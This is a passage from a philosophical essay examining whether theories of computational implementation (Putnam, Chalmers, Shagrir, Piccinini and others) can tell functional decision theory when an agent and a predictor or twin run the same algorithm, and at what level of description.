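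Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues only that every open system implements the trace of a given program on a given input over a finite period, and takes this to be enough to show that no computational account of conscious experience can succeed. The argument has some force against such accounts, because it is odd to think that what a person feels now depends on what their brain would have done in other circumstances. It has much less force against FDT. An FDT agent wants to know what the twin or predictor would do if the decision went differently, and it could not learn this from a rock that merely passed through the same sequence of states once.

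### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows that the stricter definition is still too permissive. Under it, any object that contains a clock and a dial implements every inputless automaton. A clock is a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it. A dial is a part that can take any number of positions and stays in whichever one it is put.

The machine with two separate loops, A–B and C–D, shows how. The table gives the machine state paired with each combination of clock and dial:

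| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

If the dial is at 1, the object goes through A, B, A and B. If the dial had been at 2, the object would have gone through C, D, C and D. An extra photon makes no difference, because the clock is reliable. Every state of the machine now has physical counterparts, and each leads to the right successor. States in the final column need successors too, so Chalmers assumes that the clock has infinitely many states. Most objects have suitable parts. Marks on a rock could act as a dial, and Sprevak points out that anyone could add a clock by putting a wristwatch inside.

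This shows that requiring the right behaviour in unrealised cases is not enough. Chalmers attributes the problem to the automata's lack of inputs. A machine without inputs can only go through a fixed sequence of states from wherever it starts, like a wind-up toy, and nobody would describe a mind that way. An agent's decision function, like a mind, takes inputs.

### Adding inputs

When a machine takes inputs, what it does next depends on both its current state and the input it receives. Putnam claimed that anything implements every automaton of this kind that has the same inputs and outputs as it does, whatever goes on inside. He did not claim that a rock implements such automata.

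Chalmers gives an example of how strange the consequences of Putnam's result would be. One machine outputs 0 whatever number it receives. Another exhaustively checks whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. The two machines give the same output for every input, but the second does far more work. If Putnam is right, anything that implements the first also implements the second.

Putnam's construction fails here because, as before, it fits only the inputs that the object actually received. It can be repaired if the object has a memory that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, for example by keeping a list of them. Each physical state then belongs to one history of inputs, and we can pair it with whatever state the automaton would have reached after the same history. A dial accounts for any automaton states that this leaves out. All the required conditionals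 now hold, so a device that always outputs 0 implements the prime-tester if it also has a list of its inputs and a dial. Chalmers calls the result counterintuitive but accepts it for automata of this type.

How much this matters for FDT depends on whether subjunctive dependence requires the same function or the same algorithm. The two machines compute the same function by different algorithms. On Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, which mentions only functions, the repaired construction adds no false matches, because every system it admits already computes the function. But if FDT requires the same algorithm, that adds almost nothing to requiring the same function, because any two systems with the same behaviour would share all their algorithms, provided that each kept a list of its inputs and had a dial.

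Both versions assume that we know what counts as an input or an output. Sprevak distinguishes a weak and a strong way of deciding this. The weak way allows any mapping from events at an object's boundary to inputs and outputs. The triviality problem then returns, since the boundary is itself a constantly changing physical object. The strong way requires inputs and outputs to be of the right physical type. A word processor, for instance, has to take keystrokes and produce text, which a wall doesn't do.

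FDT can't easily use either reading. Under the weak one, walls count as running programs. The strong one would exclude the alien calculator, whose keys and display might look nothing like those on our calculators, and a computer simulation of a human agent, which outputs a voltage rather than reaching for a box by hand.

### Parts that vary separately

Chalmers's own solution is to describe computations with a different kind of automaton, the combinatorial-state automaton. Each of its overall states is a list of values, one for each component. The components might correspond to the squares of a tape or the neurons in a brain. The rules say how each component's next value depends on the current values of the others and on the input. To implement the automaton, a physical system must have a separate part for each component, and every combination of the parts' states must lead to the right next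 combination.

This condition is demanding because an automaton with 100 on–off components has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible overall states, and the physical system must be disposed to transition correctly from each one.

It also defeats the trick with the memory. Suppose a system has three parts and each keeps a list of its own inputs. The rules will usually make the first part's next state depend on the second and third parts, but the first part's list is the same whatever states they are in, so its next state will often be wrong. To avoid this, each part would have to record the full state of all three parts at every step. Each record would then triple in length every step, so after 100 steps it would be 3<sup>100</sup> (about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>) times its original length. Chalmers concludes that such a system would soon be larger than the known universe, and that a realistic object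 can implement a complex automaton only by having the right causal structure among its parts.

Chalmers admits that an impossibly large system of this kind would still meet the definition, although it doesn't seem to be running the computation. One suggested repair is to require a single uniform mechanism behind each transition, but Chalmers leaves the details to others.

Sprevak sees a different weak point, which is that a list of components is easy to rewrite as a single number. For instance, the list 2, 1, 3 can become 2² × 3¹ × 5³ = 1500, and factorising 1500 recovers the list. So the new automata are only the old ones in another notation, unless the physical parts have to be independent of one another. Chalmers requires this independence and proposes that each part occupy its own region of space.

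Sprevak argues that separate regions are neither necessary nor sufficient. They are not necessary because a system could store different components as signals of different frequencies in the same place. An ordinary computer also moves data around its memory during a calculation, as Chalmers acknowledges. To show that separate regions are not sufficient, Sprevak imagines dividing an object into neighbouring regions. By Putnam's argument, each region implements any automaton we like, and we can treat what happens at the shared borders as the inputs and outputs that connect the regions.

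The first half of this criticism is convincing, but the second half is less so. Putnam's argument only shows that some regions go through the right states on one occasion. Sprevak says that it is not hard to extend the result to unrealised cases, but does not show how. Those cases are the ones that require Chalmers's ever-growing records, because a region of a rock would have to respond correctly to combinations of its neighbours' states that never occurred.

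The meaning of independence is still unsettled. Mallah (2014), in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, proposes a test based on information instead of location, while Sprevak favours looking at what the parts represent. Sprevak concludes that the triviality arguments refute the bare mapping account, that requirements about unrealised cases and inputs do not save it, and that Chalmers's full account will not block the arguments until someone explains independence properly. Any account has to be clear, avoid triviality and make no reference to minds, and Sprevak finds it easy to meet two of these demands at once but hard to meet all three.

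Many philosophers give up the third demand and let people's interests help decide what a system computes. *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism?*, for example, takes the view that scientists should use whichever computational descriptions best serve their purposes. That may be good enough for science, but it is less helpful to an agent who faces Newcomb's predictor and wants to get the most money. To know which description of the predictor serves that purpose, the agent would already need to know whether the prediction depends on its choice.

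### Counting and cost

Even without a full account of independence, we can estimate how much the requirement about unrealised cases excludes. Imagine a device with ten internal states and two possible inputs. A rule has to name one of ten next states for each of the twenty combinations of state and input, so there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible rules. The device obeys one of them, and by relabelling its ten states we can make it fit at most 10! = 3,628,800 rules, or about one in 28 trillion. Putnam's method would fit the device to all of them, because it has to match only a single run and can divide the device's physical states as finely as needed.

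This is reassuring about the scale of the problem, but it assumes that the device comes with a fixed list of ten states. The clock and the input memory caused trouble because they supplied as many states as the mapping required. It is also unclear what the list would be for a brain. A tiny fraction can still be a large number, and for FDT even two surviving descriptions are too many if they pair the same output with different acts.

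Another reply is that in Putnam's and Searle's examples the mapping does all the computing. The forum writer Davidmanheim points out in *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* that the whole numbers could replace the rock. We could pair the first step of any computation with 1, the second with 2, and so on, but nobody would say the numbers were computing anything. Someone has to run the computation elsewhere to know what to pair with each number. With a real computer, the mapping is simple compared with the computation.

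A commenter on an essay by Mike Johnson, of the Qualia Research Institute, attributes a related test to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. A process contributes no computation to the solution of a problem if consulting it would not help anyone solve the problem faster. A chess computer can help a player find a good move, but a waterfall can't, because translating the movements of the water into chess moves would take as much work as choosing the moves without it.

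Commenters on Davidmanheim's post object that the mapping is only an interpretation, which doesn't move the atoms in the rock and which nobody has to write down. This is a fair objection to the word "refuting", as Davidmanheim partly concedes, because the mapping account only requires that a mapping exist, however much computation it would take to find. Davidmanheim also argues that mapping every program onto a rock would mean solving the halting problem, that is, determining for every program whether it will ever stop, which is provably impossible. This does not affect Putnam's construction, which covers finite automata over a finite period.

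A limit on how much computation a mapping may require is more promising as an extra condition than as a refutation, and it suits FDT quite well. We can quickly learn what an agent will do by consulting an accurate simulation of it, but not by consulting a rock. But the condition excludes only mappings that require a lot of computation, and reading a minus sign as a plus requires almost none.

### What is left for FDT

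If the bare mapping account were correct, FDT would be unusable. Suppose an automaton goes through the steps of an agent's deliberation about Newcomb's problem and ends in the state "one box". Both the economy and the weather would implement it over the same period. Under a different grouping of its states, the economy would also implement an automaton that ends in "two boxes". The agent would have to imagine the economy changing with its decision, but in opposite directions under the two groupings, and it would have no reason to prefer either grouping. The same problem would arise for ordinary decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella. MacAskill only supposed that such a match existed, but Putnam's argument would guarantee one.

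Chalmers's conditions remove that guarantee. Part of the economy would need a separate component for each component of the agent's decision-making, and it would have to respond correctly even to observations that nobody made. That could happen by chance, but there is no reason to expect it. If it did, Yudkowsky and Soares could say that the economy contained a working copy of the agent's reasoning, much as an alien calculator contains a working copy of addition. MacAskill would presumably still find this consequence absurd, but it would follow only if an extraordinary coincidence had occurred.

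This protection is strongest for complicated computations. Chalmers accepts that every system implements a trivial one-state automaton and that most implement a two-state one. In its briefest description, a decision in Newcomb's problem pairs one situation with one of two acts, and a great many things have that much structure. To exclude them, a defender of FDT has to require that a system match the algorithm over many situations, or in the steps between observation and act. The defender also has to restrict the mappings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that even under a causal account of implementation, every neural network implements every algorithm if the mappings are unrestricted.

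These conditions do almost nothing to resolve the case of MacAskill's calculators. They concern which states lead to which, and reversing the meaning of a sign or a lamp changes none of those transitions, including the ones that never occur. Chalmers says there will generally be further restrictions on how to map inputs and outputs, but does not specify them. He also replies to Searle that an observer may choose among several computational descriptions of a system, but each is still objectively true or false of it. That answers the claim that computation depends only on the observer. But applying FDT requires knowing which of the true descriptions to use, and Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that even theories designed to avoid Putnam's conclusion are consistent with a weaker version of it.

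## If a rock does not run every program, can a brain still run several at once?

Under Chalmers's conditions, a rock does not run every program, but Shagrir describes a simple electronic device that meets those conditions and still carries out two computations at once. Shagrir doesn't think every object is like this, and allows that physical systems may often run only one program of a given complexity. But FDT would have a problem if even a few brains or predictors ran two, because an agent needs to know which function is its own.

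### One device, two gates

The device has two input wires and one output wire, each carrying between 0 and 10 volts. Its output is high (above 5 volts) if both inputs are high, low (below 2.5 volts) if both are low, and middling otherwise. To use it as a logic gate, an engineer has to sort the voltages into 0s and 1s. The table shows two ways of doing so:

| Inputs | Output | If 1 means above 5 volts | If 1 means above 2.5 volts |
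|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middling | middling | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middling | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middling, middling | middling | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middling, high | middling | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

Both columns describe the same device. With the threshold at 5 volts, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. With the threshold at 2.5 volts, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it is an OR gate.

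Unlike Putnam's groupings of the rock's states, Shagrir's groupings combine neighbouring values of a single physical quantity, much as engineers do with real chips. Each column also holds for every pair of inputs the device could receive, so both readings pass Chalmers's test, which also covers situations that never arise.

Shagrir combines such gates with a second device, whose output is low if either input is low, high if both are high, and middling otherwise. This device is an AND gate at either threshold. A chain of four devices that alternates the two kinds performs AND four times at the 5-volt threshold, but AND, OR, AND, OR at the 2.5-volt threshold. Shagrir argues that someone could build a machine of any size this way, and that it would run two programs with the same number of gates. He admits he has no proof that this extends to a program complex enough to be a mind.

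The device that is an AND gate at both thresholds can also be two copies of that gate in different states. If both its inputs are at 3 volts, its output also falls between the thresholds, so the device computes 0, 0 → 0 at one threshold and 1, 1 → 1 at the other. An FDT agent made of such parts might be running its decision function on two different observations at once, and FDT treats these as two separate questions.

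Not every regrouping works. Shagrir describes another device as an XOR gate (1 if exactly one input is 1) at the higher threshold and a NAND gate (0 only if both inputs are 1) at the lower, but the NAND description conflicts with his own rules for the device. Under those rules, two inputs of 3 volts produce a middling output and two inputs of 7 volts produce a low one. At the lower threshold, both pairs count as two 1s, but the first gives 1 and the second gives 0, so the device is not a NAND gate or any other gate. Chalmers's conditions therefore exclude some rival readings but leave others.

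Chalmers accepts that one piece of matter could have more than one mind, and compares this to a powerful computer running two AI programs. That may be acceptable in a theory of mind, but in FDT each function the brain computes would have its own set of twins and predictors. An agent's brain might match a predictor under one interpretation and a stranger in another city under another. If the agent has to imagine a change in everything that matches it under any interpretation, MacAskill's problem about the economy returns on a smaller scale.

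### Swapped labels

MacAskill's calculators don't require any regrouping of physical states. The display either shows a minus sign or doesn't, and the only question is what the sign's presence or absence stands for. *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* (Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, 2022) distinguishes this problem from that of which physical states to group together. Both are forms of labelling indeterminacy, in which there is no fact about what a system's physical inputs, states and outputs stand for, so several computations are equally well supported.

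A gate with two voltages shows how swapped labels work. Suppose it outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. It is an AND gate if 5 volts stands for "true". If 5 volts stands for "false", it is an OR gate, because the output is then true whenever at least one input is. The same happens in arithmetic. Papayannopoulos and colleagues take a machine that adds and reinterpret each number *x* as 2 to the power *x*. The sum 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 2 × 4 = 8, so the adder is now a multiplier. Slide rules work this way, since the user adds two lengths and reads off a product.

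These examples also weaken one reply to MacAskill, which is that a calculator's keys and display must follow the same sign convention. That rule distinguishes his calculators only because addition stays the same when every sign is reversed. AND becomes OR when every label is reversed, so a similar rule for gates would not settle which of the two a gate computes.

FDT can't avoid the problem by referring to algorithms instead of functions either. Papayannopoulos and colleagues point out that two different functions are never computed by the same algorithm, so if it is indeterminate which function a system computes, it is at least as indeterminate which algorithm it runs.

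Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, in *The Indeterminacy of Computation* (2021), think computational indeterminacy is widespread. They argue that, except in special cases, a system's physical dynamics do not determine which function it computes. They also suggest that one brain structure may perform several cognitive tasks, each through a different computation. Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in a short book of the same title, describe indeterminacy as a case where a system potentially computes several functions and no fact settles which it is actually computing. That is very close to what MacAskill says about predictors.

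Most proposed remedies use something beyond the device's dynamics to select one computation. To be useful to FDT, a remedy must also correctly determine whether an agent and a predictor run the same algorithm when they differ in history, body and notation. As a test case, suppose the agent is a person who will reach for a box by hand. The predictor uses a silicon machine finished last week. The machine simulates the person's brain neuron by neuron, and lights a green lamp if the simulated person takes one box and a red lamp otherwise.

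### What the states represent

Shagrir's solution is the semantic view, which holds that what a system's states represent determines which function it computes. On this view, the voltage device implements both AND and OR but computes only one of them.

The best argument for this view comes from cases in which the same gate explains different behaviour. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir describes a gate connected to a robot arm with pressure sensors on the left and right of its grasping surface. In one set-up, high voltages represent pressure, and a high output represents pressure on at least one side. In the other, low voltages represent pressure, and a low output represents pressure on both sides. We would explain the arm's movements by saying the gate computes OR in the first set-up and AND in the second. Since the gate is the same in both, the difference must come from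 something outside it, and Shagrir thinks it comes from what the voltages represent.

Critics object that the semantic view is circular if computation is supposed to explain how minds represent things. Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), replies that such an explanation must include a separate account of representation that does not presuppose minds. FDT can avoid this dispute because it isn't meant to explain representation. But it requires that, on the semantic view, the person and the simulation compute the same function.

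If sameness of computation requires sameness of content, it is doubtful that the person and the simulation perform the same computation. States of the person's brain represent boxes and money, while the corresponding states of the machine arguably represent states of the person's brain. On a strict version of this view, even a perfect simulation would be a different computation, and FDT would recommend taking both boxes. Shagrir's version is more lenient. He thinks a pocket calculator would still perform the same computation if someone decided that its 0 and 1 stood for an apple and an orange. On his version, content matters when it changes how we should group the physical states, or when it turns an OR into an AND, as with the arm. So the person and the simulation could perform the same computation, as long as their contents determine corresponding groupings and labels.

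It is less clear what would give the machine's states those contents. Shagrir allows different standards for different systems. A theory based on information or biological function might apply to brains, while the contents of a laptop's states might come from its designers and users. By the second standard, the predictor decides what the lamps mean. This brings back the case of a predictor who calls the red lamp "one box" but fills the opaque box when the green one lights up. The semantic view might then supply a fact about which function the machine computes, but someone who wants the money would need a different fact.

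The philosopher Frances Egan denies that the arm example requires representation. In the *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan argues that the gate's causal organisation fixes how it responds to each voltage, and that the relevant facts outside the gate, about how the voltages it receives affect what the arm does, are also causal. For Egan, these facts fully determine the computation, and talk of what the voltages represent is a "gloss" on them.

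Egan seems right that wiring can determine which computation is performed in this example, a role Shagrir gives to content. *From computational indeterminacy to the causal relevance of mental content* (2026) disputes the contrast between content and causes, arguing that content can be causally relevant even though computation does not respond to it. But FDT could try using the wiring without settling whether content is causally relevant.

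### What the mechanism is for

Piccinini's *Computation without Representation* (2008) develops an account of this kind. On his mechanistic view, we find out what a system computes by explaining how its parts work and what they contribute to the larger system, without mentioning what anything represents. The relevant surroundings might be a keyboard and display for a computer, or sense organs and muscle fibres for a brain. For instance, if outputs above 2.5 volts move an arm and lower ones do not, Shagrir's original device is an OR gate. The view is attractive because engineers and biologists already know how to discover such facts.

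Shagrir responds by describing a different arm, which moves a little when the output is between 2.5 and 5 volts and a lot when it is higher. If a small movement counts as moving, the device is still an OR gate, but if only a large one counts, it is an AND gate. The ambiguity is now in the arm's movement instead of the voltages, and including more of the surroundings may only move it again. We could prevent this by specifying inputs and outputs physically, but then a robot with metal arms could never perform the same computation as a human.

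The first half of this dilemma is less serious in Newcomb's problem than in general. The rules of the game define what counts as taking one box, and the payoffs don't depend on how far the person's arm moves, so we have a principled way to group the person's outputs. The second half is more serious, since a physical requirement would exclude a simulation that has no hand. Looking only at the outputs' effects doesn't help either, because the person's output has a different effect (taking a box) from the machine's (filling one).

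Some mechanists appeal both to a system's wiring and to its function, which they might explain by what evolution selected it to do or what someone designed it to do. In *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (2025), Fresco, Artiga and Wolf use a system's wider functions, including effects far beyond its immediate surroundings, to choose between rival computations when local facts do not settle which one it performs. This looks promising for biology, where a cell's contribution to an animal's survival could favour one reading of its signals.

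It fits FDT less well. The person's brain presumably has the function of guiding action, while the machine's function is to forecast. If functions are part of what makes two computations the same, even a perfect simulation doesn't run the same computation as the person. If they serve only to choose between groupings, as the phrase "when needed" in the paper's abstract suggests, the person and the machine could still match. But the match would then depend on facts about history or design that may make no difference to the prediction. For example, a psychological twin that came together by chance last week has no evolutionary past, so on some accounts its brain would have no functions. A prisoner who wants to know whether the twin will cooperate has no reason to care whether its brain has functions.

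The same point applies to other views on which a system's surroundings help determine what it computes, a position that *Miscomputing Individualistically* calls computational externalism and describes as dominant. On this position, two atom-for-atom duplicates in different environments can compute different functions. An externalist can therefore give a principled reason for interpreting identical brains differently, even though they looked like the safest case for FDT.

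Notation causes a separate problem. In an online discussion of his 2008 paper, Piccinini distinguishes functions on numbers from functions on strings of symbols. Addition of numbers is the same function in Arabic or Roman numerals, but he thinks we should identify computations by their actual inputs and outputs, such as strings of digits. This standard settles MacAskill's question about the calculators. They compute different functions, because one produces "7336" where the other produces "−7336". But a calculator that uses Roman numerals then also computes a different function from an ordinary one, and presumably Yudkowsky and Soares's alien calculator does too. Piccinini's standard therefore separates systems that FDT needs to treat as computing the same function.

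### Which description serves the purpose

Another option is to accept that a system computes only relative to a way of describing it. *Computation in Context* adds a labelling scheme to the usual relation between a system and a computation. The scheme specifies how to group the physical states and what the groups stand for. The same gate then implements AND under one scheme and OR under another, and there is no further fact about which it really implements.

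The paper defends this with a comparison from the logician Gottlob Frege. A pile of playing cards doesn't have a number until someone says what to count, since it may be 52 cards but only one pack. Counting still isn't arbitrary, because the question "How many cards are there?" has a definite answer. Similarly, once we fix a labelling scheme, we need an experiment to find out whether a circuit implements AND. Engineers also have good reasons for choosing a scheme. They design modern chips to have one stable state near 0 volts and another at about 2 or 3 volts, and a scheme that ignored these states would not help anyone use the chip. Which state to call 1 is more a matter of convention, and some early electronic computers used the opposite convention.

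In *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir compare choosing a computational description of a brain with choosing between physical theories that fit the same evidence. They argue that the methods scientists use to confirm physical hypotheses can also give rational grounds for choosing one computational description.

This explains well how cognitive science can proceed despite indeterminacy. But FDT has to compare a brain with a computer, and *Computation in Context* makes its largest concession about such comparisons. If the best schemes for computers group states by electromagnetic properties, while the best ones for brains rely partly on chemistry, then brains might compute nothing under the first kind of scheme, and computers nothing under the second. The paper accepts that scientists in different fields could sometimes "talk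 past each other", but expects that they can usually avoid misunderstanding by stating which scheme they are using.

Stating the scheme does not help the person facing the two boxes, because FDT's advice changes with the scheme and MacAskill objects that nothing favours one scheme over another. The person also cannot pick the more profitable scheme without already knowing whether the prediction depends on the choice.

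### What the labellings share

We could keep only what the labellings have in common instead of choosing between them. Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation without representation*, takes the pattern of voltages to be the whole computational structure. On this mechanistic view, Shagrir's device is a processor that distinguishes three kinds of input and transforms them in a certain way. People can use it for the logical operations AND and OR, but neither is part of the computation. Papayannopoulos and colleagues place Coelho Mollo (2018), in *Functional individuation, mechanistic implementation*, close to this position, since he also identifies the computation with the device's basic three-part pattern.

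On this view, we can still tell many devices apart without any facts about representation, history or purpose. For instance, one gate might give 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts, while another gives 0 volts only when both are at 0 volts. Dewhurst grants that either could serve as an AND gate in a suitable machine, but if both were in the same machine, we could easily distinguish them without knowing what any voltage meant.

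The view draws too many distinctions. An adder whose parts respond to three ranges of voltage has a different structure from one whose parts respond to two, so Dewhurst says they perform different computations even when both always give the right sum. He sees that this could imply that no two physical systems are ever computationally equivalent. He considers either letting experts say which physical differences matter or accepting the conclusion. Fresco and Miłkowski (2019), in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, look for a mechanistic account that avoids this problem by giving the system's surroundings a role.

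Defenders of FDT could not accept the conclusion that no other system computes the person's function, because FDT would then add nothing to CDT, even when the predictor ran a flawless simulation. Shagrir makes a similar objection to identifying a mind with the most detailed description of its causal structure. On that view, a person would no longer count as having a mind if some of their neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two. Similarly, an FDT agent and its twin would no longer compute the same function if they differed in such a detail.

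Dewhurst allows that the two adders share an algorithm, and FDT might need only that. We then have to say what the adders share once we ignore the extra range of voltages. A natural answer is that two systems match if they are isomorphic, meaning the same apart from their labels. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* applies this test to MacAskill's calculators and finds that they match, since adding or removing the minus sign turns one set of answers into the other. The person and the simulation also match, despite their different histories, bodies and notation.

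This suits FDT's purposes better than the other accounts. A machine that reliably displays the opposite of what someone will do is as informative as one that displays the same thing, so an agent should take both into account. The test also gives a sensible result for the adder that doubles as a multiplier. Adding 6288 and 1048 corresponds to multiplying 2<sup>6288</sup> by 2<sup>1048</sup>, and anyone who knows the sum is 7336 can write the product as 2<sup>7336</sup>.

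An agent still has to know which of the machine's outputs goes with which act. For a single decision, an isomorphism does not settle this. There are two acts and two lamps, and we can pair them either way. Considering several situations helps. Suppose the person takes one box when the predictor simulates brains and both boxes when the predictor looks only at eye colour, and that the machine lights green for the first situation and red for the second:

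| Situation | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor simulates brains | one box | green |
| Predictor looks only at eye colour | both boxes | red |

The machine's column matches the person's only if green is paired with "one box". MacAskill's alternative reading, on which green means "two boxes", would make the machine wrong in both situations. The pattern shows which lamp corresponds to which of the person's acts, whatever we call the lamps.

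This answer depends on having matched the situations first. A critic can restore the opposite pairing by also swapping the machine's inputs, so that what we took to be the first situation is now the second. For a real predictor, causation might rule out this swap, because information about the person's situation reaches the machine through a scan or a camera. That reply would not work for twins or calculators that have never had any contact.

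Isomorphism also doesn't settle how to group physical states. Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe a device whose output voltage is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and middling otherwise. If only high voltages count as 1, the device is an XOR gate, but if middling voltages also count as 1, it is an OR gate. Swapping labels can't turn one gate into the other, since XOR outputs 1 for two of the four input pairs and OR does so for three.

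Suppose a predictor uses this device as the last step in a simulation, and both inputs are high. The output is middling, which is 0 for an XOR gate and 1 for an OR gate. If the mechanism that fills the opaque box responds only to voltages above 5, we need the XOR grouping to tell whether the money is there. If it responds to anything above 2.5, we need the OR grouping. So Egan's kind of causal fact can determine the grouping at this last step, without any appeal to representation or evolved function. It cannot do so as easily for the thousands of earlier steps, where different groupings may lead to the same output and the same money in the box.

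## How much detail must two agents share to count as running the same algorithm?

Even if we settled what every voltage, lamp and minus sign stands for, an FDT agent would still need to know how much of its own process another system must share for the two to count as running the same algorithm. This depends on the level of description, meaning how much detail counts when we compare two processes.

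### One agent, three descriptions

Suppose an agent in the twin prisoner's dilemma is a computer program. Its most detailed description is its source code, or the exact sequence of physical states its machine goes through. Its algorithm is a less detailed description, and the function it computes from inputs to outputs is the least detailed. If this dilemma is the only input we consider, the function has only one output, either "cooperate" or "defect".

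Suppose the agent could face any of three partners: an exact copy, a version translated step by step into another programming language, or a stranger who cooperates with everybody out of habit. The table shows which partners count as running the same algorithm as the agent, and what FDT recommends if the agent treats the other partners' choices as fixed.

| Level | Exact copy | Rewrite in another language | Stranger who always cooperates |
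|---|---|---|---|
| Source code or physical trace | same: cooperate | different: defect | different: defect |
| Algorithm | same: cooperate | same: cooperate | different: defect |
| Function, for this dilemma only | same: cooperate | same: cooperate | same only if the agent cooperates: no settled advice |

FDT's supporters presumably want the answers in the algorithm row. At the level of source code, the agent and its rewrite both defect and get $1,000 each instead of $1,000,000. At the level of the function, the agent may treat the stranger as a twin and cooperate, which costs it $1,000 because the stranger was going to cooperate anyway. With these payoffs, too fine a level costs much more than too coarse a level. If mutual cooperation paid only $1,500 and defecting still added $1,000, the coarse level would cost more.

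The neuroscientist David Marr proposed a similar and very influential set of levels in *Vision* (1982). His computational level covers what a system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs and what steps connect them. The implementational level covers the physical machinery. A cash register, for example, adds because addition suits the rules of buying and selling. It might add decimal digits one at a time from the right, using either gears or circuits.

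Marr thought we need all three levels to understand a system, so his scheme gives no reason to prefer one. FDT's advice depends on the level, so anyone applying it has to choose one. Marr's computational level also covers the reason for the computation as well as the function computed, so a stranger who cooperates from habit is arguably not solving the same problem as the agent, even though both produce the same output.

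### Only exact copies

At the finest level of detail, FDT becomes the "Self-FDT" mentioned earlier, which reliably secures cooperation only between exact copies. Game theorists found the same weakness when they studied players who submit programs that can read each other's source code. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* recounts that cooperation in this research at first required the two programs to be identical. A program that cooperates only with its own text will defect against a copy of itself with one variable renamed.

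Even an exact copy of an agent may not count as running the same algorithm, because the node in FDT's formal rule depends on what the agent has observed. If the agent is in a red room and its copy is in a blue one, their choices belong to different nodes. Real twins would always differ in some way like this. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species that independently develop and adopt the same theory of rational choice, and compare this to the human and alien calculators. The two species' code and observations would presumably have very little in common.

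Sometimes an agent can prove that it and its twin will make the same choice despite their differences. A commenter on the essay by Bentham's Bulldog imagines an agent that is written in C and sits in a red room. Its twin sits in a blue room and is written in a language identical to C except that upper and lower case are swapped. The agent supposes that FDT cooperates in the red room, then takes the record of the steps leading to that choice and swaps "red" with "blue". The record is still valid, so FDT also cooperates in a blue room with a twin in a red one. Since swapping upper and lower case never changes what a program does, the twin cooperates too. The same argument shows that if the agent defects, so does the twin. The agent therefore compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and cooperates.

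This is a good answer for the rewrite in the table, and it doesn't rely on statistical correlation. But it works because the differences are superficial and the agent knows exactly what they are. Nobody could give such a proof for two human brains. There is also no general method for proving that two programs compute the same function, which is a standard result in the theory of computation.

### Sameness of algorithms in computer science

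The algorithm row of the table depends on our being able to tell when two programs express the same algorithm. The logician Richard Shore listed finding a precise definition of this sameness among his "probably pie-in-the-sky" problems for the twenty-first century. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, argue that the problem has no solution.

Shore wanted an equivalence relation, which sorts things into separate classes. Everything must be equivalent to itself. If A is equivalent to B, then B must be equivalent to A, and if B is also equivalent to C, then A must be equivalent to C.

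Blass and colleagues begin with Euclid's algorithm for finding the largest number that divides two others. The modern version divides one number by the other and keeps the remainder, while Euclid's version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. For 20 and 6, the modern version needs two divisions and Euclid's needs five subtractions, and both give 2. Most mathematicians call both versions Euclid's algorithm. But the subtraction version is slower, and a child who has not learned division can follow it, so the two could also be called different algorithms.

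Describing the two versions at a lower level doesn't help, because it can remove the distinction we wanted to examine. Suppose we program both on a Turing machine, a very simple abstract computer, and write the numbers as tally marks. The natural way to divide tally marks is by repeated subtraction, so the two programs become identical.

Blass and colleagues think the answer also depends on what we want the algorithm for. They describe two ways of feeding one program's output into another. One stores the whole intermediate result, which is fast but needs a lot of memory. The other recalculates each character whenever the second program needs it, which is slower but needs very little memory. Someone with strict limits on time or memory should treat these as different algorithms, while someone with a powerful computer could treat the difference as a detail.

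Their last argument applies even when one person judges for one purpose. Quicksort sorts a list by repeatedly splitting it into smaller lists. In practice, programmers often stop splitting once a list has *M* or fewer items, and finish with insertion sort, which puts each item into its place one at a time. Changing *M* from 10 to 11 hardly seems to produce a new algorithm. But if *M* keeps rising until it equals the length of the original list, the program never splits the list and is just insertion sort. Each program in the series seems to be the same algorithm as its neighbours, but the first and last seem to be different, which an equivalence relation doesn't allow.

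This matters for FDT because its graph has one node for the decision function, with arrows to every system that computes it. In a series of agents, each slightly different from the last, either all of them share a node, including the two at the ends, or two almost identical neighbours have separate nodes, which is the kind of sharp line that MacAskill finds arbitrary.

Blass and colleagues argue from examples rather than prove a theorem, and a defender of FDT could reply that precise equivalence relations between algorithms do exist. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Algorithms, equivalence of* calls algorithms equivalent if they give the same results for the same inputs, and allows stricter versions that also compare the history of the computation. But it is hard to justify choosing one of these relations over the others. Gurevich and Huggins (1998) titled their paper *Equivalence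 is in the Eye of the Beholder*, rejecting the idea that one relation is correct.

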